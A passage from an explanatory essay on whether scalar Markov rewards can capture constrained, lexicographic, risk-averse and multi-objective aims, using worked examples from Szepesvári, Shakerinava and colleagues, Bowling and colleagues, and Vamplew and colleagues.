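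Whether the aim is reasonable depends on what the limit is for. Suppose the second reward measures a taxi's safety margin, and the taxi plans to drive LL if a coin lands heads and RR if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the taxi faces LL for certain, which breaks the limit, so it would now prefer to abandon the plan. It can keep to the plan only by counting the safe trip it would have made on tails, and that trip doesn't make the passenger in the car any safer. A limit on a fleet's average emissions makes more sense, because the clean trips really happen. But then the outcome that matters is the fleet's whole year, and a manager's ranking of whole years could satisfy independence.

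Constraints can also require an agent to act at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example in which an agent starts in either a left or a right state. Suppose the states are rooms and the agent is a robot that starts in the left room 80 per cent of the time. There it can stay and earn nothing, or cross to the right room and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If it starts in the right room, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must again be at least 0.

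If the robot always crosses, its expected second reward is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which is too low. If it never crosses, its expected main reward is only 0.2. It does best by crossing a quarter of the time, which gives 0.4 on the main reward and exactly 0 on the second. If it started in the left room only 60 per cent of the time, it should cross two-thirds of the time. Its best policy in the left room therefore depends on how often it starts somewhere else.

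The obvious way to get a single reward is to add the two, with the second multiplied by a weight λ. Crossing is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the robot always crosses, and if it is above 1, the robot never does. If λ is exactly 1, both choices are worth 0, so the robot has no reason to cross a quarter of the time. Szepesvári also points out that deliberate randomness is hard to justify in systems like self-driving cars, because people want to know why the car acted as it did.

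### Priorities that admit no trade

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The limit on the second reward breaks this axiom too. Let A be the toss between RL and RR, let B be a toss between LR and RR, and let C be LR. A and B both meet the limit and A has the higher main reward, while C breaks the limit. Any gamble between A and C also breaks it, however small the chance of C, so the gamble is worse than B until that chance reaches 0, when it suddenly becomes better. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option here, but by their own figures RR meets the limit.)

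Absolute priorities are a simpler example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. A later version of the entry notes that a weaker claim, that enough of one value outranks any amount of another, may be compatible with exact measurement. For instance, a single number can represent the weaker claim if a friendship has a utility of 2 and n chocolates have a utility of n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1. No number of chocolates is then worth a friendship, but a 25 per cent chance of a friendship is worth the same as one chocolate.

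Trumping requires more than one number. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, still have expected utilities if each utility can be an ordered list of numbers. We compare the first numbers in two lists and look at the second ones only if the first are equal, much as we alphabetize words. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order.

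Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the lists need to be. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) found a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Under their Safety First axiom, any chance of one particular catastrophic outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, the catastrophe has utility (−1, 0) and each safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility.

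Suppose a delivery company counts a fatal accident as the catastrophe and each parcel as 1:

| Route | Chance of a fatal accident | Parcels if there is no accident | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 2% | 100 | (−0.02, 98) |
| Back road | 1% | 10 | (−0.01, 9.9) |
| River road | 1% | 12 | (−0.01, 11.88) |

The motorway ranks below the other two routes on the first number, despite its 100 parcels. Those two tie on the first number, so the river road ranks highest because it is better on the second.

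Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events. If the van delivers 5 parcels before taking the river road, and there is no discounting, the total is (−0.01, 0.99 × 5 + 11.88) = (−0.01, 16.83). Although the van has already delivered the first 5 parcels, they count for only 4.95 because a later catastrophe cancels whatever came before it. With suitable discounting, these problems always have a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point. Constrained problems may have no such policy, because they break independence as well as continuity.

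We can try to do the same with one number by subtracting a large penalty for a fatal accident. On these three routes, any penalty above 8,612 parcels makes the river road the best, so 10,000 works. But if a new road opens with a 1.5 per cent risk and 200 parcels, the van will take it, because its score of 197 − 150 is higher than the river road's 11.88 − 100. Whatever the penalty, the van will accept more risk for more parcels if the added risk is small enough or the load is large enough. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that simpler scalar rewards may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

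The ordered list also ranks keeping the van in the depot above every route if staying there carries no risk, because that option scores (0, 0). Most people who say that safety comes first don't mean this. Shakerinava and colleagues say their approach suits only aims that people can't trade off, which may be less common in practice. Continuity therefore seems a fair description of most human aims, though perhaps not of a rule such as "never let the program leave its test environment".

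### Remembering past luck

Even preferences with a utility function may not have a Markov reward, since that also requires temporal γ-indifference, and an aim that involves risk often violates it. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first gets 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses to take 0 or 1. It likes a high average total but dislikes variance, which measures how widely the total varies. Suppose its score is the average minus three times the variance:

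| Policy | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Take the opposite of what luck gave | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent does best by taking the opposite of the number it got first, so it has to remember that number. If its state doesn't include the number, no Markov reward can make this policy the only best one, because some policy that ignores the past is always at least as good under such a reward. Adding the first number to the state fixes this, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for taking the opposite number and 0 for taking the same one.

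This fixes the agent's behaviour, but there is a deeper problem with its preferences. It prefers 2 for certain to 0 for certain. But a fair toss between 2 and 0 has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 1 − 3 × 1 = −2, and the agent would rather have 0 for certain. Turning down a chance to win 2 at no risk isn't a sensible kind of caution. These preferences also violate independence, and adding memory to the state can't turn them into an expected utility.

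The kind of caution that Bernoulli and Cramer described doesn't have this fault. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total. It first receives either 0 or 9 by chance, then chooses between 1 for certain and a fair toss for 3 or nothing. After receiving 0, it takes the certain option, which has a utility of 1, while the toss has an expected utility of 0.87. After receiving 9, it takes the toss, which has an expected utility of (√9 + √12)/2 = 3.23, while the certain option has a utility of √10 = 3.16. The agent satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the only obstacle to a Markov reward is that its choice depends on its past winnings. If we add the running total to the state, we can make each reward the change in the total's square root. Going from 9 to 12, for example, earns 0.46. These rewards match the agent's utility exactly, and it has to remember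 only one extra number.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that scalar Markov rewards can't express many tasks with several objectives or an aversion to risk. It adds a third class, modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be told to make sure it can always get back to its starting point. A designer who knows which doors in a building lock behind the robot can penalise going through them, but the same penalties may be wrong in another building.

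### Many drives

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply to Silver and colleagues, who had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They point out that weighted combinations can miss good compromises. Suppose a taxi has three ways of driving, which score 10 for safety and 0 for speed, 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and 4 for each. Whatever weights we choose, as long as they add up to 1, one of the first two gets at least 5 and the balanced option gets only 4, so the taxi never chooses the balanced option. But if we multiply the two scores, the balanced option gets 16 and the others get 0. The product is still one number, so the example is an objection to weighted sums, not to scalar reward in general. Vamplew and colleagues raise a stronger objection when they mention lexicographic priorities, which no single number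 can represent.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, company and much else, and the importance of each changes with circumstances. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. They conclude that no single reward signal could combine these drives, but Keramati and Gutkin's formula for distance from a set point combines them into one.

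Hamidi and Deacon also think scalar reward is too narrow, but they concede that having many drives doesn't rule it out. Their objection is based on the form of the drives. Because an animal's temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits, they think a drive is more like a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit faces a constrained problem, which can violate the independence axiom and may require the animal to randomise how it forages.

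This argument has a gap, because the constraints that break independence limit an expected value, but an animal dies when its actual blood sugar gets too low, whatever the average would have been. A single utility function can treat death as a very bad outcome and rank every gamble by the chance of it. Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that some animals allow themselves a fixed amount of risk, and their argument from lethal limits doesn't provide it.

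They also take their point about grass and grasshoppers to show that completeness fails for an organism's ultimate goal of persisting. But evolution has no preferences, so it can't have incomplete ones, and a particular grasshopper could still rank everything that might happen to it.

### Finding the number

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) interprets the reward hypothesis to mean that we can always convert a problem with several objectives into one with a single reward. To do this, we first choose a function that combines the scores for each objective into one score. Then we find a reward whose expected sum equals that score for every policy and starting state.

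The second step can be impossible. No weight made Szepesvári's robot cross a quarter of the time, and no penalty gave safety absolute priority on every possible road. The first step can also be impossible if the person's values are as unsettled as Nora's. More often, though, a suitable function exists but people don't know what it is. The newsletter article *Reward is not enough* makes this complaint about agents with several priorities, such as being healthy and having a career. It doubts that we will find the right reward function, or that it will stay right if we do, but it doesn't deny that suitable ones exist.

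Much of what Vamplew and colleagues say supports this second complaint. Even if a squirrel maximises a single reward called "survival", that doesn't help anyone write a reward that would produce squirrel-like behaviour. They recommend keeping the objectives separate so that people can inspect and change the trade-off later. Suppose one plan scores 5 for safety and 2 for speed, and another scores 1 and 6. An agent that records only the totals has 7 for each. If its owner then decides that speed should count double, the totals become 9 and 13, but the agent can't work this out from the old totals. An agent that kept the scores separate can change its plan immediately. This is a good reason to keep them separate, even if a single number can rank the plans at any given moment.

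Defenders of scalar reward must also account for evidence that people's choices often break the axioms. They can use Bowling and colleagues' distinction between goals and behaviour, since a chess player who blunders still wants to win. But this answer weakens the claim that a forced choice reveals a trade-off. If inconsistent choices don't show that a person's goals are inconsistent, a single choice to skydive doesn't show exactly how much security the person would give up for excitement. A defender could count only the choices that people stand by after careful thought. That would exclude the blunder, but it might not help with Nora, who could think about the two careers for another month and still find that $500 a year makes no difference.
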